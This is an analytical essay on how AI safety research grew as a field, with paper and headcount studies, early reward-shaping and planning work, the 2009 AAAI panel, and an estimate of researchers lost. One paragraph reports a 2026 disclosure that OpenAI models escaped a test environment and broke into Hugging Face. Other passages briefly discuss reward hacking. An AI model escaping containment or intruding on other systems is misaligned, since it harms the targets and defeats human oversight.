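The three groups did not stay separate. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he became joint head of the new Superalignment team in 2023. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but dissolved it in May 2024, and Leike went to Anthropic. Soon afterwards, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

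DeepMind's team had more continuity. Legg now leads the company's AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, and Krakovna and Everitt still work at Google. Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley professors who helped start CHAI, is Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment.

CHAI won a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice its first grant, to expand its research and student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. It also relied on the wider risk community for technical and administrative support, which came from a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy thought universities often struggle to pay for such support flexibly.

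On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

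In *Pacing the Frontier*, a user called akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, at least three of whom signed (Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman). *AI Safety Gridworlds* had eight, at least three of whom signed. Joseph Carlsmith, whose essay had done badly with machine learning researchers in 2022 and who now works at Anthropic, also signed.

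The letter shows how far concern has spread inside the companies, but it is poor evidence of recruitment into safety research. Many signatories are software engineers, and some are salespeople or recruiters. They also signed a week after a serious incident, so some may have started worrying only that month.

### Several causes at once

The new teams formed soon after the change of style in 2016, but it is hard to tell whether that change led to them, because much else changed at about the same time. Substantial grants had begun in 2015, and in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, a result that Google DeepMind describes as "considered a decade ahead of its time". Mentions of AlphaGo on Google Scholar rose from 110 in 2015 to 2,180 in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind*. Someone who took up safety research in 2017 might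 have done so because of the money, the new problems, the jobs or AlphaGo's win, and might not have known which of these was the reason.

All three groups started after these changes had begun, so comparing them cannot show what AlphaGo contributed. DeepMind's earlier history is a little more informative. It had a founder who cared about safety from the start and a very rich owner from 2014, but its safety research became visible only in 2016, so private concern and money were evidently not enough. The delay also had little to do with anybody's essays, since Legg had said in 2010 that he would concentrate on safety once a team was making good progress towards AGI.

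CHAI and the two company teams all worked on learning systems with the field's own methods. The companies could pay far more and had the most exciting technology, while CHAI had a professor whose problem was close to his colleagues' existing research. Among the people on record, CHAI drew more newcomers than the companies did, so high salaries and impressive technology were probably not the main attraction. This supports the critics, because it suggests that academics would take up the subject when a colleague put it to them in familiar terms.

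This support is limited because neither Dragan nor Pieter Abbeel had to change fields. Both had already written the 2016 paper with Russell, and Abbeel had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since 2004. A professor can also join a centre as a collaborator while spending most of his time on something else, whereas Amodei and Christiano made safety their full-time work.

MIRI is a fourth case, because by then it also had money. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for it in 2016, "despite strong reservations" about its research agenda, and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. The second grant came to $1.25 million a year, slightly more than the $1.11 million a year that CHAI, also in Berkeley, received from the same foundation. MIRI did not gain a faculty of computer scientists with the money. But Russell had his colleagues before he had the grant, and he could supervise doctorates,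 which MIRI could not, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the problems each group chose.

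## Counts of papers, citations and researchers

The staff lists of three research groups show little about the thousands of machine learning researchers who worked elsewhere. Several teams have tried to measure safety work across the whole field by counting papers or people. Their totals range from a few hundred papers to tens of thousands, mostly because the teams define safety research differently.

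### What each team counted

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three academic databases for publications from 1985 to 2019. They wrote 13 search strings for different topics, such as "adversarial examples" for inputs that fool a neural network, and adjusted them until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They did not read all the papers, and much of what they found looks like ordinary machine learning. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems. Their search for AI ethics included "friendly AI", as well as "superintelligence" combined with "risk", so they counted much of the early community's vocabulary as ethics instead of technical safety.

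Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used much stricter criteria. In November 2023 they searched two of the same databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They read the resulting 2,783 candidates and kept 383, dropping any paper whose authors did not give a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation.

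The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the broadest count of AI safety articles. Its staff found no accepted definition of the field, so they wrote one, which a computer model applies to articles with English titles and abstracts (ETO, *How we define AI safety tools*). *The state of global AI safety research*, also from ETO, estimates that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. Notable clusters of this work dealt with gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, which MIRI was not founded to study. Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022) had earlier used CSET's map of science, which groups papers by their citations, to examine robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Of these three, only reward learning, which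 means teaching a system its goals, is close to the early community's central problem.

Two other teams looked at conference papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations.

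Only *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) systematically included forum writing. It covers posts from the AI Alignment Forum and papers from arXiv, where researchers share work before peer review.

| Count | Years | Where they looked | Safety items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | To November 2023 | Mostly peer-reviewed papers | 383 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026 | Three conferences | 2,328 |
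| Kirchner and colleagues | To 2022 | Alignment Forum and arXiv | 2,138 posts and 707 papers |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Twelve conferences | 2,874, plus 609 that also concern ethics |
| ETO | 2017–2022 | English-language AI articles | About 30,000 |

### Whether anything changed in 2016

If the early community's style and problems had been keeping many researchers away, safety papers should have multiplied soon after people restated the problems for machine learning in 2016. Most of these counts cannot test this because they start too late. ETO's begins in 2017, and the conference counts begin in 2019 and 2020. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report growing numbers since 2016, but their chart begins in 2015, so it includes only one earlier year.

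Juric and colleagues' data covers earlier years and shows a significant increase from 2015, the year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. Research on interpreting and explaining AI systems contributed most to the increase. Work on adversarial examples, then a recent discovery in deep networks, also grew strongly. Reward hacking and interruptibility, which are much closer to the early community's concerns, remained small topics.

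Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review has a similar balance. They sorted the papers they reviewed into eight kinds of risk, the largest of which was noisy data and outliers. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which included machines that resist correction, machines that modify themselves and the few papers directly about existential risk. They assume that deep learning's spread caused part of the growth. Their evidence supports this, since a company that sells an image classifier needs it to handle bad photographs whether or not its staff know Bostrom's work.

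The conference figures are the hardest to reconcile with a large group of researchers waiting for a better invitation.

| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted at the three conferences | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7.1 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 6.6 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15.3 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 41.5 |

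Three years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed experiments for students to run, these conferences accepted a total of nine safety papers. Safety papers' share of accepted papers rose most between 2023 and 2024, when researchers had ChatGPT and its competitors to study.

The count of nine is probably too low. In 2019 the same conferences accepted many more than nine papers on adversarial examples alone, so the classification must have left out most work that was not presented as safety research. But even if the true number was several times higher, safety was still a very small subject at these conferences in 2019, when any student could already read about it in machine learning terms.

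Most of the growth in safety papers since 2019 has come from outside the safety organisations. They backed five of the nine papers that year, but only 150 of the 954 accepted in 2026. This is good evidence that many machine learning researchers will work on safety without joining the community first, but weak evidence that they would have done so in 2010, because interpretability and training language models to behave well are now among the largest topics, and the systems these researchers study did not exist then.

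### Citations of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

None of these studies tracks how often other papers cited this one each year, or classifies the papers that did. The studies themselves use it in different ways. Juric and colleagues list it among general surveys of the field, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use it as a starting point for finding other papers. Raji and Dobbe cite it to criticise it, while the DeepMind team behind *AI Safety Gridworlds* built test problems on similar themes. A citation count would combine all these uses with single mentions in introductions. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citations, partly because a citation is a noisy sign of how someone received a piece of research.

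"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also made the counts harder to interpret. Three of Juric and colleagues' 13 searches were for "reward hacking", "safe exploration" and "distributional shift", all problems on its list. Roytburg and Miller drew their safety keywords from recent surveys organised around the same five problems. Someone who studied one of these problems in 2008 under another name is therefore less likely to appear in the results, and part of any rise after 2016 may come from wider use of these terms rather than from more research.

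### Growth of the field and growth of its share

Machine learning as a whole was growing very fast, and safety papers would have multiplied even if researchers had been no more interested in safety than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of the 10,000 machine learning papers in one year are about safety, and some years later 400 of 40,000 are. Safety papers have increased eightfold, but the field has grown fourfold, so at the old share there would have been 200 anyway. The share has only doubled, from 0.5% to 1%. In general:

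growth in safety papers = growth of the field × growth in safety's share

By ETO's figures, safety's share of AI research became about 1.8 times as large between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number of safety articles grew 315%, to 4.15 times its 2017 level, while AI research as a whole grew 132%, to 2.32 times. ETO's *The state of global AI research* attributes much of the overall growth to language processing and computer vision.

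| Data | Safety papers multiplied by | The field multiplied by | Safety's share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| ETO, 2017–2022 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Three conferences, 2019–2024 | 41 | 3.3 | 12 |

On ETO's broad definition, the growth of AI research contributed more to the increase in safety papers than any new preference for safety did. At the conferences, the change in safety's share of papers mattered much more than overall growth, but this calculation is fragile because it starts from nine papers. If the classification missed another nine in 2019 and none in 2024, the share would have grown about sixfold rather than twelvefold.

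ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* raises the total to about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%, and again puts safety at about 2% of all AI research. The 2% is an average over six years, so the share could still have been rising.

Growth has also varied between countries. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones were about safety in 2017 to 2021. But ETO's *AI safety* shows that the yearly number of safety articles rose by 66% for American organisations, 139% for German ones and 365% for Chinese ones between 2019 and 2024. The manners of a community based in California and Oxford are unlikely to explain why Chinese engineers avoided the subject before 2019 or took it up afterwards, so much of the recent increase probably has little to do with the dispute about recruitment.

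Papers are also a poor measure of how many people changed subject. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who had written safety or ethics papers, but 78% of them had only one paper in the collection. A doctoral student who helps with one study of how to trick a chatbot and then returns to computer vision is counted even though he hasn't changed subject.

### How many people worked on it

Headcounts are closer to what the critics care about. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese listed organisations that work on reducing existential risk from AI and estimated how many full-time researchers each had. He used staff pages where he could, and otherwise asked employees, analysed publications or looked at LinkedIn. He excluded work on problems such as biased algorithms or the safety of self-driving cars. His total was about 300 technical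 researchers and 100 others.

McAleese also collected earlier estimates. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours thought the field had about 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022. *Vox* gave about 50 technical researchers for 2020, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 for 2021. The estimates used different definitions, so McAleese's higher figure for 2022 partly reflects a longer list of organisations. His count of non-technical researchers was even less reliable, and a commenter who went through it thought about 55 was more accurate.

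By 2025 McAleese's estimate had risen to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers. A member of CHAI objected that McAleese had put its technical staff at 10 when it was nearer 18. The member also said he had missed many Chinese groups and most academics who do safety work without calling their group a safety organisation. McAleese agreed that he had counted only people at safety organisations.

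McAleese's growth curve is no guide to the early years. In his 2022 estimate, he assumed that each organisation had added researchers at a steady rate since it was founded. On that assumption, an organisation founded in 2000 with ten researchers in 2022 would have had about six in 2013. MIRI, which was founded in 2000, had one that year. The 28% annual growth he calculated for 2000 to 2022 therefore comes largely from his assumption. His 2025 list also dates Krueger's research group to 2016, when Krueger was still a student.

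The rough totals still help in judging how large the loss could have been. If Todd is right about 2017, adding ten machine learning researchers whom the early community had put off would have enlarged the field by a third. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports that 15,920 people submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019. Losing even a tiny share of machine learning researchers could therefore have been very serious for the people working on AI risk.

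The headcounts also confirm that ETO measures something much broader. If 300 people had written ETO's 30,000 articles over six years, each would have averaged about 17 a year. Most of the authors must have been people McAleese did not count.

### Publishing outside peer review

Much of the community's own research never reached the databases. Kirchner and colleagues found three times as many Alignment Forum posts as arXiv papers, with theory mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The combined output rose from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, but some of this rise came from people starting to use the forum, which opened to the public only in 2018. The apparent fall in arXiv papers after 2019 came from a gap in the collection. *Unintentional AI safety research* also cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, in which about half of the respondents said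 they mainly shared their research on the forum.

Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. According to Transformer, they usually answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said conferences were also too slow. Even the fastest take about three months, he said, which at the leading edge of AI is like three years elsewhere.

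These are recent explanations, and the early community had less reason to hurry. But the belief that everyone worth talking to was already involved would have been just as bad for recruitment in 2010. A student who searched the academic literature for work on controlling AI would not have found LessWrong posts, and could not have counted his own posts towards a job. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes other channels the community had, but those probably worked best on people who already read the forums.

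Separate publishing also affected the community's reputation. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics felt as suspicious as they would of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger wrote on LessWrong that unsupported claims on the site led some established researchers to think its users were very confident and knew very little. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. This testimony supports the critics more directly than the paper counts do, but it comes from a few people and mostly concerns the years after 2015.

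Some of the apparent growth may come from existing community members changing where they publish. A database that covers only conferences would count Christiano as a new safety researcher when he began publishing at them, although he had encountered LessWrong years earlier.

Unpublished work distorts the numbers in the other direction. Juric and colleagues note that MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private for security reasons. According to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be cleared. The published record may therefore understate safety research at the leading companies just when they were hiring most.

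The counts can also rise when researchers describe the same work differently. Suppose that 100 papers on robustness appear every year, and that five of them give safe AI as a motive in 2014 and 60 do in 2020. Under Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's rule, safety research would have grown twelvefold, although nobody had changed subject. Juric and colleagues had a different problem. They left out research on verifying software because they could not write a search that separated the relevant papers from the rest.

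Some of the relabelled work predates the dispute. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from 11 works, one of which is a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Ng helped found a line of research that safety researchers now treat as their own, but he never joined them and later publicly dismissed worries about AI risk.

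## Could outreach in the style of machine learning have worked before 2014?

Established AI researchers took up questions the early community cared about more than once before 2014, including in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. The critics recommend a sustained effort to interest machine learning researchers in catastrophic risk through the field's own conferences and methods. Nobody tried exactly that, but several people tried part of it, and their results give a rough idea of how a full effort would have gone.

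### A call to arms in 1994

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop a machine from doing harm while it obeys orders. Both were computer scientists at the University of Washington, and Etzioni later polled AI fellows about superintelligence. They presented the paper, subtitled "a call to arms", at a leading AI conference. In one of their examples, someone tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files.

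They worked on planning, in which a program uses a logical description of the world to find a series of actions that reaches a goal. They proposed giving the planner two kinds of standing instruction. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition the agent must never make false, even under direct orders. A "restore" constraint lets the agent make a condition false as long as it later restores that condition, but an order overrides the constraint when the two conflict.

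Suppose the constraint is that every file must either be on tape or still exist. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Deleting a file that is not on tape would violate the constraint, so the planner can either copy the file to tape first or rule out the deletion and search for another way to free space. The check takes little computation, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of effects and the length of the constraints.

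Weld and Etzioni noticed a problem much like the one with Amodei's later cleaning robot, which would try to stop other people from changing anything. They warned that an agent that tidied up after everyone might undo what other users were trying to do, and they avoided the problem by assuming that only the agent changed the world. They also assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its world, and listed removing these assumptions as the most important open problem.

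The paper had almost everything that critics found lacking in the early community's work. It came from respected insiders, used a standard method, and ended with a list of problems for others to solve. The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research helped fund it, so such work could get public money if it was classed as planning research. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) responded directly in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms*, but no field formed around the question. This is evidence that good style was not enough in the 1990s, though one paper is a small effort, and neither Weld nor Etzioni had a programme of grants or workshops to follow it up.

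### A bicycle that rode in circles

Machine learning researchers had also encountered what people now call reward hacking. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

The next year Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), such as how close the bicycle is to the goal, and pays the program for the change in that score:

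extra reward = γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

If γ, the weight on later rewards, is 1 and each lap of a circle takes the bicycle 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back, the bicycle earns 10 points a lap for ever under the original scheme. Under the new scheme it also loses 10 points a lap, so circling earns nothing overall. Ng and his colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best.

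So by 1999 the field had an example of the problem, a theorem and a practical remedy. This supports the critics, because anyone introducing the early community's worry to machine learning researchers could have started from a result they already accepted. But researchers regarded the circling bicycle as a design mistake they knew how to fix. They would have needed another argument to conclude that such mistakes might one day be catastrophic.

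In 2000, Ng and Russell published a paper on the reverse problem, inferring a reward from behaviour. They showed that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour. They therefore chose, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Researchers took up the method because it helped them program robots and vehicles. This is the best early example of many machine learning researchers working on a problem relevant to AI risk, but they did so without adopting the concern about that risk.

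### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did have the concern. In 2001 he published a proposal for using learning and reward to make superintelligent machines safe. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic values. The method that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017 begins similarly, by learning to predict what people want, but people keep correcting those predictions while the program learns.

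Yudkowsky's example of a universe full of smiling faces began as a criticism of this proposal. In a 2006 draft chapter, he cited Hibbard's article as a case of technical failure and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. Hibbard (2006) answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one kind of neural network, and that even a simple network could learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He thought Yudkowsky was assuming a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to see this difference, and accused him of preferring "drama over reason".

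Yudkowsky took the dispute to a wider audience in *Magical Categories*, an essay for Overcoming Bias. Hibbard's objection has a weakness, because a machine can distinguish two things without its reward depending on the difference. The circling bicycle, for example, had not mistaken the goal's location. But Hibbard still called the claim an error six years later.

Hibbard did concede a different point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), that his machine would alter people so that they became easier to satisfy. He credited two formal treatments of the general problem, one by Marcus Hutter and one by FHI's Daniel Dewey. As the critics would predict, a mathematical argument in the language of reinforcement learning had persuaded him after a vivid example had failed to. By then the Singularity Institute was also on better terms with him, and Muehlhauser interviewed him for the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard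 Dialogue on AGI*.

This example involves only one man, and the two arguments concerned different faults. The field did not lose a recruit over the quarrel, since Hibbard kept publishing on the subject throughout. His proposal had little chance of reaching machine learning researchers, whatever Yudkowsky wrote about it, because it first appeared in a computer graphics magazine's visualisation column.

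### The Summits and the textbook

The Singularity Summits reached far more people than Hibbard did, and some of the speakers, such as Sebastian Thrun, were leading AI researchers. But the summits were public conferences with Ray Kurzweil as a headliner, and they gave working scientists no research problem to work on. Their clearest result for AI was DeepMind's introduction to Peter Thiel. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that the institute later sold the "Singularity" brand, which it no longer needed once it had turned to mathematics.

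In December 2009 the early community's argument reached a much more respectable venue, the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig discussed Friendly AI and cited the published version of the chapter that had annoyed Hibbard. They reported Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will go on learning. They restated this as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result. The task was to find checks and balances for AI systems that change over time, and to give those systems goals that would stay friendly through the changes.

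No other text of the period put the idea before so many computer science students in the field's own terms. However, the passage was short and appeared among the philosophical questions in the second-to-last chapter of a book of more than a thousand pages. It also gave students nothing to program. Those who read that far learned that the standard textbook treated the problem as serious, but not where they could study it.

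### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Ng, Etzioni, Thrun and Milind Tambe, who had answered the call to arms. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

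The panel's report supports only part of one argument against the idea that outreach could have worked. People who doubt that idea often treat the panel as a test of it, saying that the panel put the question to leading AI researchers in their own language and that little followed.

One of the panel's three groups considered the early community's central claim by reviewing earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion". Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, record "overall skepticism" about one, as well as about a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on shorter-term problems. This was closer to arguing against the early community's message than to promoting it. Nobody on the panel belonged to MIRI or FHI, and the report attributes the worry to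 lay people, futurists and science fiction.

But the panel also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely it was. An ambitious student could have written a thesis on either topic. So the panel rejected the forecast but approved some of the research, much as the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 accepted Russell's problem without thinking it urgent.

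Not all members agreed with the summary. Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009) reports that David McAllester, a machine learning theorist who chaired the group that considered these questions, said computers would definitely outthink people one day and that it could happen within a couple of decades. A sympathetic insider with high standing in machine learning theory was therefore available in 2009, but there is no sign that anyone from the early community built a research programme with him.

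Little followed. The panel had one hour on a July afternoon at IJCAI (2009), a major international AI conference. Later that month, a newspaper article headlined *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009) gave the public more or less the opposite of the message the panel intended. The chairs called their August report interim, and it still had that label when a book reprinted it three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

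The panel's longer-term effects were larger. According to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), the panel led to a programme at Stanford University that was to report on AI every five years for a century. Loss of control was one of the programme's 18 suggested topics, and Horvitz now asked what research would help people to understand and address the danger. In 2015 at least five of the 25 panellists won grants from the Future of Life Institute's safety programme. The claim that the panel had little visible effect is thus fair for its first five years but too strong after that, although much else had changed by the time the later effects came.

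In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman gives two reasons for the lack of urgency in 2009. The warnings "came from outside AI", and the panel felt that they were too alarmist. Selman is one of the two people best placed to know, and his account agrees with the critics. But in his view, many researchers had since changed their minds mainly because machines had begun to see and hear, and he does not mention better warnings. Earlier methods for planning and reasoning had assumed that something else would supply the program with a description of its surroundings, which nothing had been able to do for fifty years.

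### Russell speaks out in 2013

Russell came closest to being the messenger the critics wanted. He had helped prove the theorem about which extra rewards are safe to add, introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Ng, and discussed Friendly AI in his textbook. From 2013 he argued in public that the field should worry about machines that pursue badly specified goals.

Some of his colleagues listened. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post on Slate Star Codex, quotes him as saying that senior people who had never voiced concern were "privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. People who agreed with him had more reason to tell him so, and the deep learning students in Montreal were not impressed. Still, within about three years of speaking out he had a research agenda, a grant and a centre at Berkeley.

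If Russell had begun in 2005, he would have had his reputation and much of the mathematics, but no funder for the centre and few learning systems that could alarm anyone. He may have waited for those reasons, or he may have started only once his own view of the danger changed. Either way, his delay is a problem for the critics, because an outreach campaign needed someone like him to lead it. He was the best candidate and knew the early community's arguments by 2009, but he did not start for another four years.

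### Money for students

Such a campaign would have been cheap. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 grants from 2015, including $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. The other 36 averaged about $150,000 for up to three years, enough to support a doctoral student for most of that time. Thiel had offered the Singularity Institute $100,000 in matching funds. A donor who gave that much every year from 2006 could have paid for one or two students at a time in computer science departments.

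Open Philanthropy describes the 2015 grant programme as the first that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI risk. Nearly 300 teams applied.

Many of the winners proposed something close to what they already did. Michael Wellman, who studied computational markets, looked at the danger that trading programs would destabilise the financial system. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist, wanted robots to explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich planned learning systems that would notice situations their designers had not foreseen and ask a person for help. Selman proposed to use the theory of computational difficulty to estimate whether superhuman intelligence was feasible. Weld returned to the subject of his 1994 paper, with a project on planning programs that can't tell good side effects from bad ones. Russell set out to infer what people want from what they do while allowing for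 their limitations, since, according to his project summary, our failure to cure cancer so far doesn't show that we don't care about it.

Open Philanthropy later reported that grantees produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or took part in 87 workshops, but it was uncertain how much of the wider benefit came from the grants. Even so, the programme shows that modest grants could get established researchers to spend part of their time on safety. Before 2012 the same money would have bought fewer experiments, because few learning systems yet showed the relevant failures. But Weld's, Selman's and Wellman's projects did not depend on deep learning, so someone could have funded similar work in 2009.

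### An estimate of the loss

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

researchers lost = pool × share reached × extra share persuaded

researcher-years lost = researchers lost × years of delay

The pool is the number of machine learning researchers who could have done the work. The share reached is the proportion of them who would have seriously considered the arguments if a campaign had presented them in the field's own style. The extra share persuaded counts only people who would have moved into safety research because of the campaign, not those who would have moved at that time anyway. The delay is the time between when they would have started safety research and when they, or people like them, did start.

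In an invented pool of 2,000 people, the campaign would have reached 20%, or 400. If it would have persuaded an extra 1% of those 400, the field lost four researchers for the five years of delay, or 20 researcher-years. At an extra 5%, the loss was 20 researchers, or 100 researcher-years.

Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the answer, so the input we know least about matters most. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above. The ranges are rough judgements.

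| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Researcher-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 2,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 10 to 40 |
| Share reached | 20% | 10% to 50% | 10 to 50 |
| Extra share persuaded | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | 2 to 100 |
| Years of delay | 5 | 2 to 8 | 8 to 32 |

The extra share persuaded contributes the most uncertainty, since its plausible values differ by a factor of 50. The size of the pool is the easiest to estimate, because Grace and colleagues found 1,634 recent conference authors to survey in 2016. The textbook and the conference session of 2009 suggest that insiders could have put the argument in front of a fifth of the field, but they are poor evidence that those researchers would have considered it properly.

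The cases provide only limited evidence about persuasion. As far as the public record shows, none of the 25 panellists moved into research on the loss of control in the five years after Asilomar. But even if each had a 5% chance of doing so, there was a 28% chance that none would. It would take 59 such people to bring that chance down to about 5%. The panellists were also eminent and settled in their careers, while the most likely recruits were students.

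The 2015 applications suggest a rough upper limit. Suppose half of the 300 applicants were AI researchers from the pool of 2,000, and that one in ten of those would have made safety their main subject. That gives 15 people, or 0.75% of the pool. The open letter, the money and the success of deep learning all encouraged people to apply in 2015, so a campaign in 2009 would probably have recruited fewer. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and a campaign aimed at students might have done better, but an estimate of 5% of the pool seems hard to justify for the years before deep learning.

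An earlier campaign would have gained more years from each recruit but probably won fewer of them, because there was less to show them. Suppose that campaigns in 2008 and 2013 each reached 400 people who would otherwise not have been reached until 2015. If the 2008 campaign persuaded 0.2% of them, it would have gained 0.8 of a researcher for seven years, or 5.6 researcher-years. If the 2013 campaign persuaded 1%, it would have gained four researchers for two years, or eight researcher-years. On these assumptions, the early community lost more by neglecting machine learning in 2013 than in 2008.

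The formula leaves out the people whom early recruits might have trained. A young professor who took up the subject in 2009 could have seen a first doctoral student finish by 2015, and that student could have taught others.

### Work on methods that deep learning replaced

Someone recruited in 2005 would probably not have worked on neural networks. Selman notes that many AI and machine learning researchers had moved away from them and did not predict their success. Safety researchers then would have studied whatever their colleagues were building, and much of their work might have been useless ten years later.

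Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper shows how this could happen. Their planner can check a constraint about files because a programmer has listed the facts that each action changes. A deep network that learns to act from the pixels on a screen has no such list, so there is nothing to check the constraint against. If three-quarters of the recruits' work had lost its value in this way, the 20 researcher-years in the first example would have been worth five.

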